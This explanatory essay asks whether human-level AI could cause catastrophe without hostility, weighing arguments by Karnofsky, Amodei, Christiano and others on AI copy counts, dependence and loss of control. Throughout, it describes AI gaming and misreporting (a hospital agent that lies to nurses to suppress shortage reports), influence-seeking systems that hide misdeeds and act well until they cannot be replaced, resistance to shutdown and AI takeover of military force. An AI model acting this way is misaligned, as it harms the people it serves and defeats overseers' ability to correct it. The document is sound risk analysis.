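# Could human-level AI be dangerous without being hostile?

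## The question, its terms and the conditions for catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Researchers describe a way it could threaten humanity without any person or machine wanting to hurt anyone. Companies build capable AI systems with good intentions, but the systems come out of training pursuing something other than what the companies wanted. By the time things go wrong, people rely on the systems too heavily to recover. Researchers describe this course of events more often than the threats usual in popular accounts, which are a machine that turns on its makers or a criminal with a powerful new tool.

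Experts disagree widely about whether that could end in disaster. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that some consider human extinction through loss of control over AI plausible. Others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Many of the best-known warnings concern machines much cleverer than people. The claim that AI of about human ability would be enough for disaster is a stronger one.

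### Terms

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. Writers on the subject more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), plans for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or any human organisation, in nearly every field. The line between the two is blurry because a company can run many copies of a human-level AI at high speed, and Shah and colleagues think this alone could lead to results beyond what people accomplish.

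An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task. Its aim is the outcome that its choices and plans work towards. "Aim" here implies no feelings. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue calculated what might follow from each move and favoured moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate, so checkmate was its aim even though it desired nothing. Karnofsky then imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, whose user asks for a great television at a great price. Its "moves" include emailing sellers and writing and running code, and deceiving a seller may turn out to work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a common misconception that an AI would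 have to be conscious to pose a threat, since training produces strategic behaviour whether or not the AI experiences anything.

The assistant might also have a slightly wrong aim, such as a high satisfaction score from the user instead of a good television. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as reported crime is for actual crime. Developers need proxies because much of training works by trial and error. The system tries something, a score records how well it did, and the training procedure adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. If the behaviour that scores best is not what people want, training still pushes the system towards it.

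A system is misaligned if, because of what it learned to pursue, it has aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. One cause is training the system on an imperfect proxy for what its developers want. Bengio and colleagues describe another, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

Dependence means that people cannot stop using AI systems without heavy loss, because the skills, staff or institutions that used to do the work are gone. A driver who uses satellite navigation for convenience can still buy a map, but a city that has torn up its tram lines cannot quickly go back to trams.

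Catastrophe means death on a civilisational scale or lasting disempowerment, which is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future. Anything less is an accident or an incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly ranks events by how badly they affect people and how hard the harm is to interrupt. Its lowest category is "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort or expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the paper's example is extinction. Catastrophe is a wider category than strict loss of control because it includes humanity surviving without power over its future, a case Stix and colleagues leave aside as too uncertain.

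### Four sources of harm

A hostile system has harming people as a goal in itself. This is the kind of AI familiar from films, and it would most likely exist because somebody built it on purpose.

An indifferent system has an aim that leaves out something people value, and does harm while pursuing that aim. According to Rendall and colleagues, the most important concern about superintelligence is that it could hurt people in this way, as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources that people need.

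A mistaken system would have acted well with better information. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

An obedient system does what harmful people ask, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. This is usually called misuse.

Shah and colleagues sort risks similarly, by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They call the misaligned system an "adversary", which can sound like hostility. The label reflects how they want engineers to guard against such a system, as if it were an untrusted insider at a company. Their definition of misalignment also covers a system with only an "instinctive" bias. They put structural risks in a separate category. These are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that changing any one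 of them would not have prevented.

Researchers disagree about how much danger a merely mistaken system could pose. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. Stix and colleagues think that once AI runs enough important systems, a "pure malfunction", a fault with no wrong aim behind it, could set off a loss of control by itself, and they doubt that anyone could show in advance that none will occur. The disagreement is largely about where AI will be used. Shah and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, but Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put it there.

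Reducing one source of danger can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do what malicious people want. They hold that techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

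Developers' interests also differ from everyone else's. Competition may force companies to trade safety work against faster releases, and many of the resulting harms fall on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues allow that "misaligned" can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the standard is the developer's intentions, a perfectly aligned system can still work against the public. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about governments, whose leaders will probably want AI that puts their own interests before humanity's.

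### Early history

Samuel Butler wrote about machines gaining supremacy over people in 1863. The mathematician Alan Turing took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. His prediction rested on machines becoming more capable than people.

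*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) does not rely on that premise. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), considered checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. These programs were not cleverer than the programmer in general. But machines act faster than people can follow, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. An off switch is then not enough, because nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand.

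Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points in a way that destroys the country, if the scoring rules do not match what its people want. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

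Later writers put the idea more briefly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that a machine devoted to making paperclips does not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could use. The economist Caplan (2016), who quoted this statement in order to reply to it, agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". The physicist Stephen Hawking had given the best-known version the year before, in an online question session that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had asked how to answer students who thought Hawking feared an evil machine. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who need not hate ants to flood an anthill in the way.

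Hawking's comparison of people to ants in the way of a dam depends on the AI being superintelligent, because ants can do nothing about a dam. People could do a good deal about AI of their own level, so any danger from it has to come from something other than superior intellect. Wiener suggested speed. Other possibilities are the number of AI systems and people's dependence on them.

### One hospital, then every hospital

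Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to forecast demand for supplies, place orders and answer messages from the wards. The developers want no ward ever to run short, but they can't measure that directly, so in training they score the agent on how many shortages nurses report. The agent can usually lower that number by ordering well. But it can also lower it by assuring a nurse that a delivery is an hour away, so that the nurse never files a report, or by moving stock from wards that seldom complain to wards that often do. Training rewards these tricks along with good ordering, and the agent ends up aiming for a low number of reports. It passes the developers' test because the test uses the same number.

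One night a dialysis unit that rarely files reports runs out of a blood thinner, and a patient dies. A pharmacist finds the storeroom shelves empty, although the screen shows stock, and borrows a box from the hospital across town. In the morning the purchasing manager switches off the AI agent that managed the supplies and goes back to a spreadsheet. The accident is grave, but the hospital is working normally within the week. The agent was indifferent. It would have been mistaken if it had misread a delivery date, or obedient if a manager had told it to hide shortages until an inspection was over.

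Ten years later, the same model orders for every hospital in the country. The purchasing departments have closed, and suppliers plan their production around the model's orders. The flaw hasn't changed, but now the quiet wards all run short in the same month, and the hospital across town has no supplies to lend. The national figures add up the same reports, so officials believe the year has been excellent. When doctors finally trace the deaths to empty shelves, they discover that switching the model off would stop all ordering at once, and that no remaining employee knows the suppliers, the contracts or the safe levels of stock.

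Stix and colleagues call this kind of exposure a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. A system may create this state by gaining access that nobody meant it to have, or people's decisions alone may create it, as in the hospitals.

Even so, this is a disaster and not a catastrophe, because the country can still recover. Its neighbours can send drugs, and retired buyers can come back to work. Similar failures would prevent recovery only if they also hit the sectors that would otherwise help, such as transport and power, and probably other countries as well.

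### Six conditions

For misaligned human-level AI to cause a catastrophe, six things would have to be true:

1. The systems pursue aims over many steps.
2. Those aims differ from the intended ones, and the difference survives testing.
3. Pursuing them costs people a great deal.
4. The systems together have the skill, numbers and access to do great harm.
5. Many of them fail or act at once.
6. People cannot notice, stop or replace them in time.

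The single hospital met conditions (1) and (2) and, for one patient, (3). The national system also met (5) and (6), but it did not meet (4) because its reach extended only to hospital supplies.

Bengio and colleagues identify three factors: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives systems the opportunity. These factors fit what they call active loss of control, in which systems work against oversight. They treat "passive" loss of control, which comes from over-reliance, separately. The six conditions cover both kinds, which is why simultaneous failure and the means of recovery are separate conditions.

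Since all six conditions must hold, doubts about them compound. If each were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it would be under 2 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and each probability has to take the earlier conditions into account because the conditions are not independent. For example, when every hospital adopts the same model, a simultaneous failure becomes more likely, and so does the loss of the staff who could have stepped in. A mistaken system, however, could do its damage without condition (2) if conditions (4) to (6) already held.

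Condition (3) can be met in two ways. One is a takeover, in which the systems gain control at people's expense. A takeover requires power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep control over resources, people or events beyond what the task was meant to involve. For example, the ordering system might steer money away from retraining purchasing staff, because a hospital with retrained staff could replace the system and end its low counts. Such behaviour is usually expected because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means, such as resources and staying in operation, serve many different aims. Karnofsky's argument that human-level systems could overpower people by sheer numbers is about a takeover.

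A breakdown can happen without any AI system seeking power. The ordering system only tries to keep its reports low, and people die because of what it neglects and because no one is left to do the work. Evidence that AI systems do not seek power would therefore make a takeover less likely, but not this kind of breakdown. Dependence is also central to the scenarios of the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

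## The view that human-level AI could overpower people by numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that human-level AI could overpower people by numbers. One skilled person working from a computer cannot overpower humanity, so a single human-level system seems unable to meet condition (4), which requires the skill, numbers and access to do great harm. In Karnofsky's view, though, a company that built one such system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it, which could together defeat everyone on Earth if they tried.

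He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He means a literal defeat, in which the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. His argument does not cover how such an aim might arise or whether many systems would cooperate. He calls the AIs in his scenario malicious, but this is also a supposition. Systems with no ill will, but with some other aim that human control obstructed, would be just as numerous.

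The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could out-plan any human opponent and develop weapons that armies could not match. Karnofsky does not dispute this, but his argument does not depend on it.

### Counting the copies

His argument starts from the gap between the cost of developing a system and the cost of using it. Microsoft spent a great deal to develop Windows, but running it on one computer costs very little. AI has a similar gap, and the machines that trained a model can run it afterwards. So:

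copies that can run for a year = operations used in training ÷ operations one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumes in a footnote that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The same amount of computation could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The developer could therefore use it to run roughly 300 million copies for a year, or 3.6 billion for a month.

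Karnofsky notes that several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist or a software engineer. He regards this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on the machines they had. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of copies, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

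His inputs draw on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used biology to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. One of her hypotheses starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Others assume that AI learns in the way neural networks did in 2020. For these, the answer depends heavily on how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises her median estimates, and dividing them by her central running cost of 10¹⁶ operations per second gives very different populations:

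| Assumption | Operations to train | Operations per second, per copy | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| Cotra: a human upbringing, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 30,000 |
| Cotra: results show within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 10¹⁶ | 300 million |
| Cotra: results show within minutes or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 100 billion |
| Cotra: results take weeks or decades to show | 10³⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 30 trillion |

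Karnofsky describes his figure of 10¹⁴ as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. It is a tenth of her figure for the human brain, 10¹⁵, but she expects an AI system to need ten times as much computation as the brain, so his figure is a hundredth of hers for an AI system. If he had used her figure for running an AI system and kept his own for training it, he would have found 3 million copies. With her figures for both, most of the rows match or exceed his total.

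The argument depends on AI learning very inefficiently, as the low row shows. If a system needs the equivalent of hundreds of millions of years of thought to become competent, its owner will then have enough machines to run hundreds of millions of copies. If it could learn as efficiently as a child, the same calculation would give very few copies.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong at first doubted the estimate of the AI population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* and checked it another way. Training a language model mostly means passing a huge amount of text through it once. With the same amount of computation, the finished model can therefore generate about as much text as it was trained on, to within a factor of ten. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on a significant fraction of the text on the internet, and a system of human ability that produced that much text would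 be doing an enormous amount of work. The commenter ended up mostly agreeing with Karnofsky, but expected the population to level off as developers ran out of new text.

The training run would also be expensive. At 2021 prices, about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, it would have cost $10 trillion. One published objection put the cost above the net wealth of the entire world, using a figure of $100 trillion for that wealth, until a reader pointed out the arithmetic error. Cotra assumed that prices would halve about every two and a half years, which would reduce the cost to about $160 billion by 2036, the year in which Karnofsky sets his example. A rich country could afford that, but Karnofsky acknowledges that 10³⁰ operations is about ten times the computation that would be available by then under Cotra's central estimate.

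### The sum with recent figures

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra's forecasts of spending growth and falling prices were close, but that she made a large mistake about efficiency. She expected researchers to get about 30 per cent more out of each operation every year, and they have been getting about 200 per cent more. With the newer figures, an updated version of her model predicts human-level AI around 2030 instead of the 2050s.

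If human-level AI arrives earlier, the first population will be smaller, because developers will have put less computation into training. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would use roughly 10²⁶ operations in 2025 or 2026 and about 4 × 10²⁸ in 2030. If each copy needs as much computation to run as Karnofsky assumes, the 2030 figure would support about 12 million copies, which is still a very large workforce but only 4 per cent of his total.

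He guessed the running cost from the brain, but estimates can now start from real systems. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's machines were producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day with its model GPT-5. Epoch AI converts this into workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needs between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would make its output equal to that of between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

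These figures allow a rough version of Karnofsky's calculation. OpenAI was using about 10²⁵ operations a day to run its models, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations equals ten days of running them. Ten days of work by 7 million workers is 70 million working days, or about 280,000 years at 250 days a year. This is roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The gap is even wider after adjusting for hours, because his copies work day and night while Epoch AI's workers work office hours.

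The population need not be a thousand times smaller than he thought. OpenAI had customers to serve, so it kept enough machines running to do the work of 7 million people every day, not just for ten days. The size of these fleets is now a better guide to the possible number of copies than the size of a training run. The fleets are also growing quickly, and OpenAI's spending on computation roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If the number of workers doubled every year from 7 million, it would pass 300 million in about five and a half years.

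Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers counts only work on tasks that AI could already do, and GPT-5 could not do everything a person can, so the estimate does not mean that OpenAI had 7 million human-level workers. A more capable system might also need far more computation for each task. Many recent models get their best results by working through a problem at great length. If the first human-level systems do the same, there may be rather few of them until developers find ways to run them with less computation. The brain-based method gives a much lower figure for the same machines, about 100,000 workers.

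Other forecasts are closer to Karnofsky's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about how AI might develop, predicts that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people, although the forecast is for superintelligent systems. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a population in the millions or tens of millions in the early years of human-level AI, and hundreds of millions are possible.

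Estimating how many AIs would be enough to overpower people is much harder. Karnofsky's claim is about an AI population roughly as large as humanity's, or larger. Seven million is about 0.14 per cent of the world's working-age population, and nobody would expect 7 million ordinary people to defeat the rest of the world. With the smaller figures, the argument has to rely on later growth or on advantages other than numbers.

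### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, adds two such advantages, skill and speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he believes a competent adviser would tell a head of state that it was possibly the most serious national security threat ever.

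Fifty million people thinking at ten times the normal speed do as much thinking as 500 million, so Amodei's country does more thinking than Karnofsky's. The two estimates are not entirely independent. Amodei was one of two technical advisers whose discussions with Cotra led to her 2020 report, although she stressed that the conclusions were her own. Amodei's geniuses are also well above human level, so his example is weaker evidence about what a large population of ordinary professionals might do.

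Amodei thinks his hypothetical country of AIs would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He then asks how likely it is to make that choice, the question that Karnofsky postponed. He rejects the idea that AI trained to follow instructions could never do this, because models have already deceived people and cheated on tests. But he also rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He thinks people who make this claim have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for a proof. He says they assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, whereas the models his company studies have a wide range of humanlike motivations learned from human writing.

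Amodei is still worried, because training can go wrong in many ways that nobody predicted. Some of the resulting behaviour will be persistent, some will be destructive, and in a very capable system it might be both. This could be dangerous whether or not any particular story about power-seeking is true. He describes the risk as real but far from certain, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

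This is more cautious than Karnofsky, who writes that anyone who accepts that AI could defeat humanity should already be worried, before hearing any reason why it might want to. The ability alone does not seem reason enough to worry, since most armies could overthrow their own governments and few try. But people understand soldiers fairly well and have centuries of experience keeping them loyal. If Amodei is right that developers cannot yet predict how their AI systems will behave, they have much less reason to trust those systems.

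### Bodies, power stations and the off switch

Amodei thinks the best counterargument to his scenario is that these AI workers would have no physical bodies, but he does not find it convincing. AI could operate machines that already exist, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up the development of robots. It could also pay or persuade people to act on its behalf, and many people already work for someone they have never met. Karnofsky makes the same point by imagining a highly skilled, fast-growing population, about as large as humanity, that lives on another planet and is trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about it.

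Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the computers, but he expects that a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself. He does not think that running only a few copies would be safe either, because the world would still be full of computers capable of running more. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading companies, so a limit that only those companies observed would leave most of these computers available to run more copies.

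A reader of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* raised a more difficult physical problem. AIs need electricity and spare parts, and people supply both. If the AIs destroyed human society, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop working soon afterwards. Another reader replied that the AIs would not need to replace the whole economy, because they could use existing computer chips for perhaps 30 years and take materials from abandoned machines while they built their own industry. The first reader answered that even this would require something like the economy of a city, with many thousands of robots as versatile as people, and perhaps as many as a million, when robots in 2022 were a long way from that.

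The objection is strong against sudden extinction, because an AI system that planned ahead would have good reason to keep people alive until it could do without them. It is weaker against disempowerment, since AIs that controlled governments and companies might leave people at work in the power stations. Open coercion may also require robots, as the reader who raised the problem thought, but most people already work for a wage and would not need to know who was ultimately paying it.

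Another reader observed that a large number of AIs working for people would resemble a slave population, and that slave revolts have historically failed. Owners know that a revolt is possible and take precautions. Karnofsky prefers to compare the situation to a collision between civilisations, which has often been disastrous for the losing side. Which comparison fits better depends on how much the AIs control before any conflict begins. Slaves seldom controlled their owners' weapons, money and communications, but companies and armies may well put AI systems in charge of all three.

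### Factories and rival governments

Karnofsky's scenario also moves very quickly from research to power. A new medicine needs trials and official approval, and a new machine needs a factory, suppliers and several rounds of testing. Having more researchers does little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. It is also unclear how a company would organise several hundred million new employees, who would need tasks, managers and some way to avoid duplicating work.

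Management is probably the smaller difficulty. Much research divides easily into separate projects, some of the copies could supervise others, and companies will have had years of practice with less capable systems. The physical delays are more serious. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects physical research in the sciences to have advanced proportionally less than digital research by 2030, and Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may hold his geniuses back. Such delays would give people more time to notice that something was wrong, but they would matter less if the AIs could do most of their damage through software or had no need to hurry. Epoch AI also expects strong incentives to remove the bottlenecks, so people may themselves do much to shorten the delays.

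Karnofsky's account barely mentions other governments. In it, one company creates a huge population of AIs and humanity faces them as a single group. But a country that fell behind might see a rival's human-level AI as a threat to its survival, and might try to steal the system, sabotage the computers or cut off the supply of chips. The leading country's government would probably take control of the project early, and might use the copies for weapons research instead of letting them earn money. Any of this could keep the AI population much smaller than the arithmetic allows.

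Rivalry could also make the danger worse. A government that feared attack would build computing sites with their own power supply and strong defences, which would make them harder to shut down. Officials might ignore signs of trouble because switching the system off would give an enemy the lead, and a country in second place would have little time for safety tests. These pressures weaken Karnofsky's assumption that the copies would multiply freely in the economy, but they offer a simpler explanation of how AI might come to control military equipment.

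Amodei, unlike Karnofsky, gives geopolitics a central place. He considers it impossible to stop AI development, because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped. He proposes denying those countries advanced chips and the equipment for making them. He believes this could delay them by a few years, which democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He admits that taking time over safety is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead. The plan works only if the leading countries spend the extra time on safety, and Amodei complains that the money to be made from AI has prevented even simple restrictions in the United States.

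Of these objections, the need for human labour most limits what a population of AIs could do by itself. But this limit lasts only while people still do the physical work, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate more of it every year.

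## The view that dependence on AI is itself the danger

Two arguments also start from ordinary commercial automation, and neither requires an AI system to plan a war on people. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a society that hands more and more decisions to AI until it can neither correct the systems nor manage without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that markets, governments and cultures have served people largely because they depended on people, and may stop serving them once AI can do the work.

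Paul Christiano's essay describes a future in which AI is in wide use before anything goes badly wrong. He wanted this account to replace the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He assumes that developers have failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the discussion under the essay, however, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

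### Getting what you measure

Part I of the essay begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Trial and error works well when success can be measured quickly. Otherwise, the helper has to understand why one answer is better than another.

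Wealth on paper differs from real control over resources in the same way. Institutions already favour what they can count. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. People now steer society partly by discussing the future they want. They will have less influence if methods developed by trial and error become much better than human reasoning at getting results.

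A proxy can work for years before it stops serving its purpose. Profit is a reasonable guide to how well a company serves its customers as long as selling useful things is the easiest way to make money. A system that searches harder for ways to make money will also find ways to manipulate customers and win over regulators, and in Christiano's account these methods eventually bring in most of the profit. Shareholders who dislike this may try to use their wealth to change it, but their advisers will be very good at convincing them that they have succeeded.

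At first, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Suppose a police department's AI lowers reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. The city adds a survey asking residents whether they feel safe, and the system learns to reassure them. No human auditor can follow what the system is doing, so the city trains an AI to audit it. The city has to score the auditor too, perhaps on how few scandals come to light later, and the auditor can score well by helping to hide them. Each correction thus relies on another proxy, which may cover a longer period than the last, but an AI can still score well on it without doing what people wanted. Christiano thinks millions of systems pursuing simple goals will eventually resist any large attempt at repair.

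There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether society was doing well. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", because people lose control over society's direction without any single disaster.

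One reader of the essay expected people to solve this problem by using AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought a society only half under human control would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would soon lose nearly all their remaining control. Both objections depend on AI becoming good at helping people think before it becomes too good at misleading them. Christiano's examples suggest the opposite order, because he lists persuading someone as easy to measure and helping them find out what is true as hard to measure.

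### Systems that seek influence

In Part II, Christiano adds AI systems that try to expand their own influence, in which he includes control of the military. He compares them to corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. He argues that anything that tends to increase its own influence will come to dominate a large system unless competitors or deliberate efforts hold it back.

Training could accidentally produce a system that wants influence and understands its situation well enough to plan. Developers deploy and trust systems that score well, so this system would have a good reason to do its task properly. They could not tell from its score alone whether it wanted influence or simply wanted to do the task.

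Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Influence is useful for many different aims, and the intended aim is a narrow target, so influence-seekers might be common among capable systems. But training changes a system gradually, and it may instil roughly the right aim before the system is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

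Such systems would be hard to weed out. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, then seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) gives the example of a system that breaks a server and gets a low score from a person. The system may learn not to do such things, or it may learn to make sure no one finds out. Christiano thinks it is unclear which of these training would teach.

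In a talk, Christiano describes a world where AI systems run the factories and data centres, write most software and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because events move too fast for people to follow. Christiano does not think this is bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could take over if all of them tried, and people are safe because the systems do not want to.

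The danger in Part II comes when society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail at once from a shared cause. Until then, people can catch and replace a system that grabs money or resists being switched off, so an influence-seeker does best by behaving well. Afterwards, its aim is the same, but it may expect to keep whatever it takes, so good behaviour no longer serves that aim best. Years of reliable service would therefore be weak evidence of how such a system would behave once people could no longer replace it.

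### Why a war or disaster is the likely trigger

Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery is hardest then. Suppose a country needs 30 days to replace its AI systems, and could hold out without them for 60 days in a normal year but only 40 in wartime. As the country grows more dependent, both numbers fall, and the wartime number drops below 30 first. The country could then survive losing its AI systems in peacetime but not during a war.

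A crisis can also start the failure by suddenly exposing AI systems to conditions unlike those they trained on. Some systems fail, and their mistakes make conditions even less familiar for the others, so more fail. Frightened people make mistakes too. If the crisis is a war, it also makes the systems' odd behaviour harder to notice and makes it harder for people to step in.

Christiano compares the systems' situation to a revolt or a coup. Each system holds back while it expects the others to stop it, and joins in once it expects them to join too. A war could change those expectations quickly. He put the probability of outcomes like this at "tens of percent".

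The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted this step. He argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have good reason to police one another. Humanity might also not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, he pointed out, but that does not make it likely. Wei Dai replied that a system might gain more from a catastrophe than from obeying the rules, particularly if it expected people to take back control later. He added that many Chinese generals became warlords in the early twentieth century without close coordination. Ngo thought joint action would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. If he is right, human-level systems working in separate firms are less dangerous in this respect than a few systems that each run a large part of the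 state.

People may also get little warning. If engineers quickly fix small failures, there may never be a warning shot, an early failure that is serious but survivable and reveals the danger. Christiano thinks that without a clear warning shot, governments might be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions.

### Who ends up controlling the armies

No AI system in this story has to plan a war, but Shulman objected that Christiano's wording hid how the story would end. A Vox article had described Part I as a future in which people became irrelevant, with no robot armies taking over. Shulman argued that by then every effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would control military force that people could not overcome, whether or not the trouble had begun with a battle.

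Christiano largely agreed. He accepted that he had not made the end state clear and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he still thought humans would lose control before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. Automated forces might ignore an order from military leaders, and any attempt to respond might fail in the same way. He worried that talking about a decisive battle would make human unity look like a solution when it could only buy time.

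He was less worried about killer robots in Part I. People can easily check whether robots are killing anyone, so he thought developers could probably train systems not to. Even so, he expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year, because technology would be advancing so fast.

Because of Shulman's objection, Christiano still has to explain how AI systems could get enough physical power to do great harm. In his story, people have already given AIs that power, whereas Karnofsky's copies have to win it. The AIs in both stories would still need human workers for maintenance.

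### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make their case without assuming that any AI seeks influence. They call an economy, state or culture "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, but institutions also have to look after people because they need their work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need may matter even more than the deliberate choices, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Even brutal regimes have needed people, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

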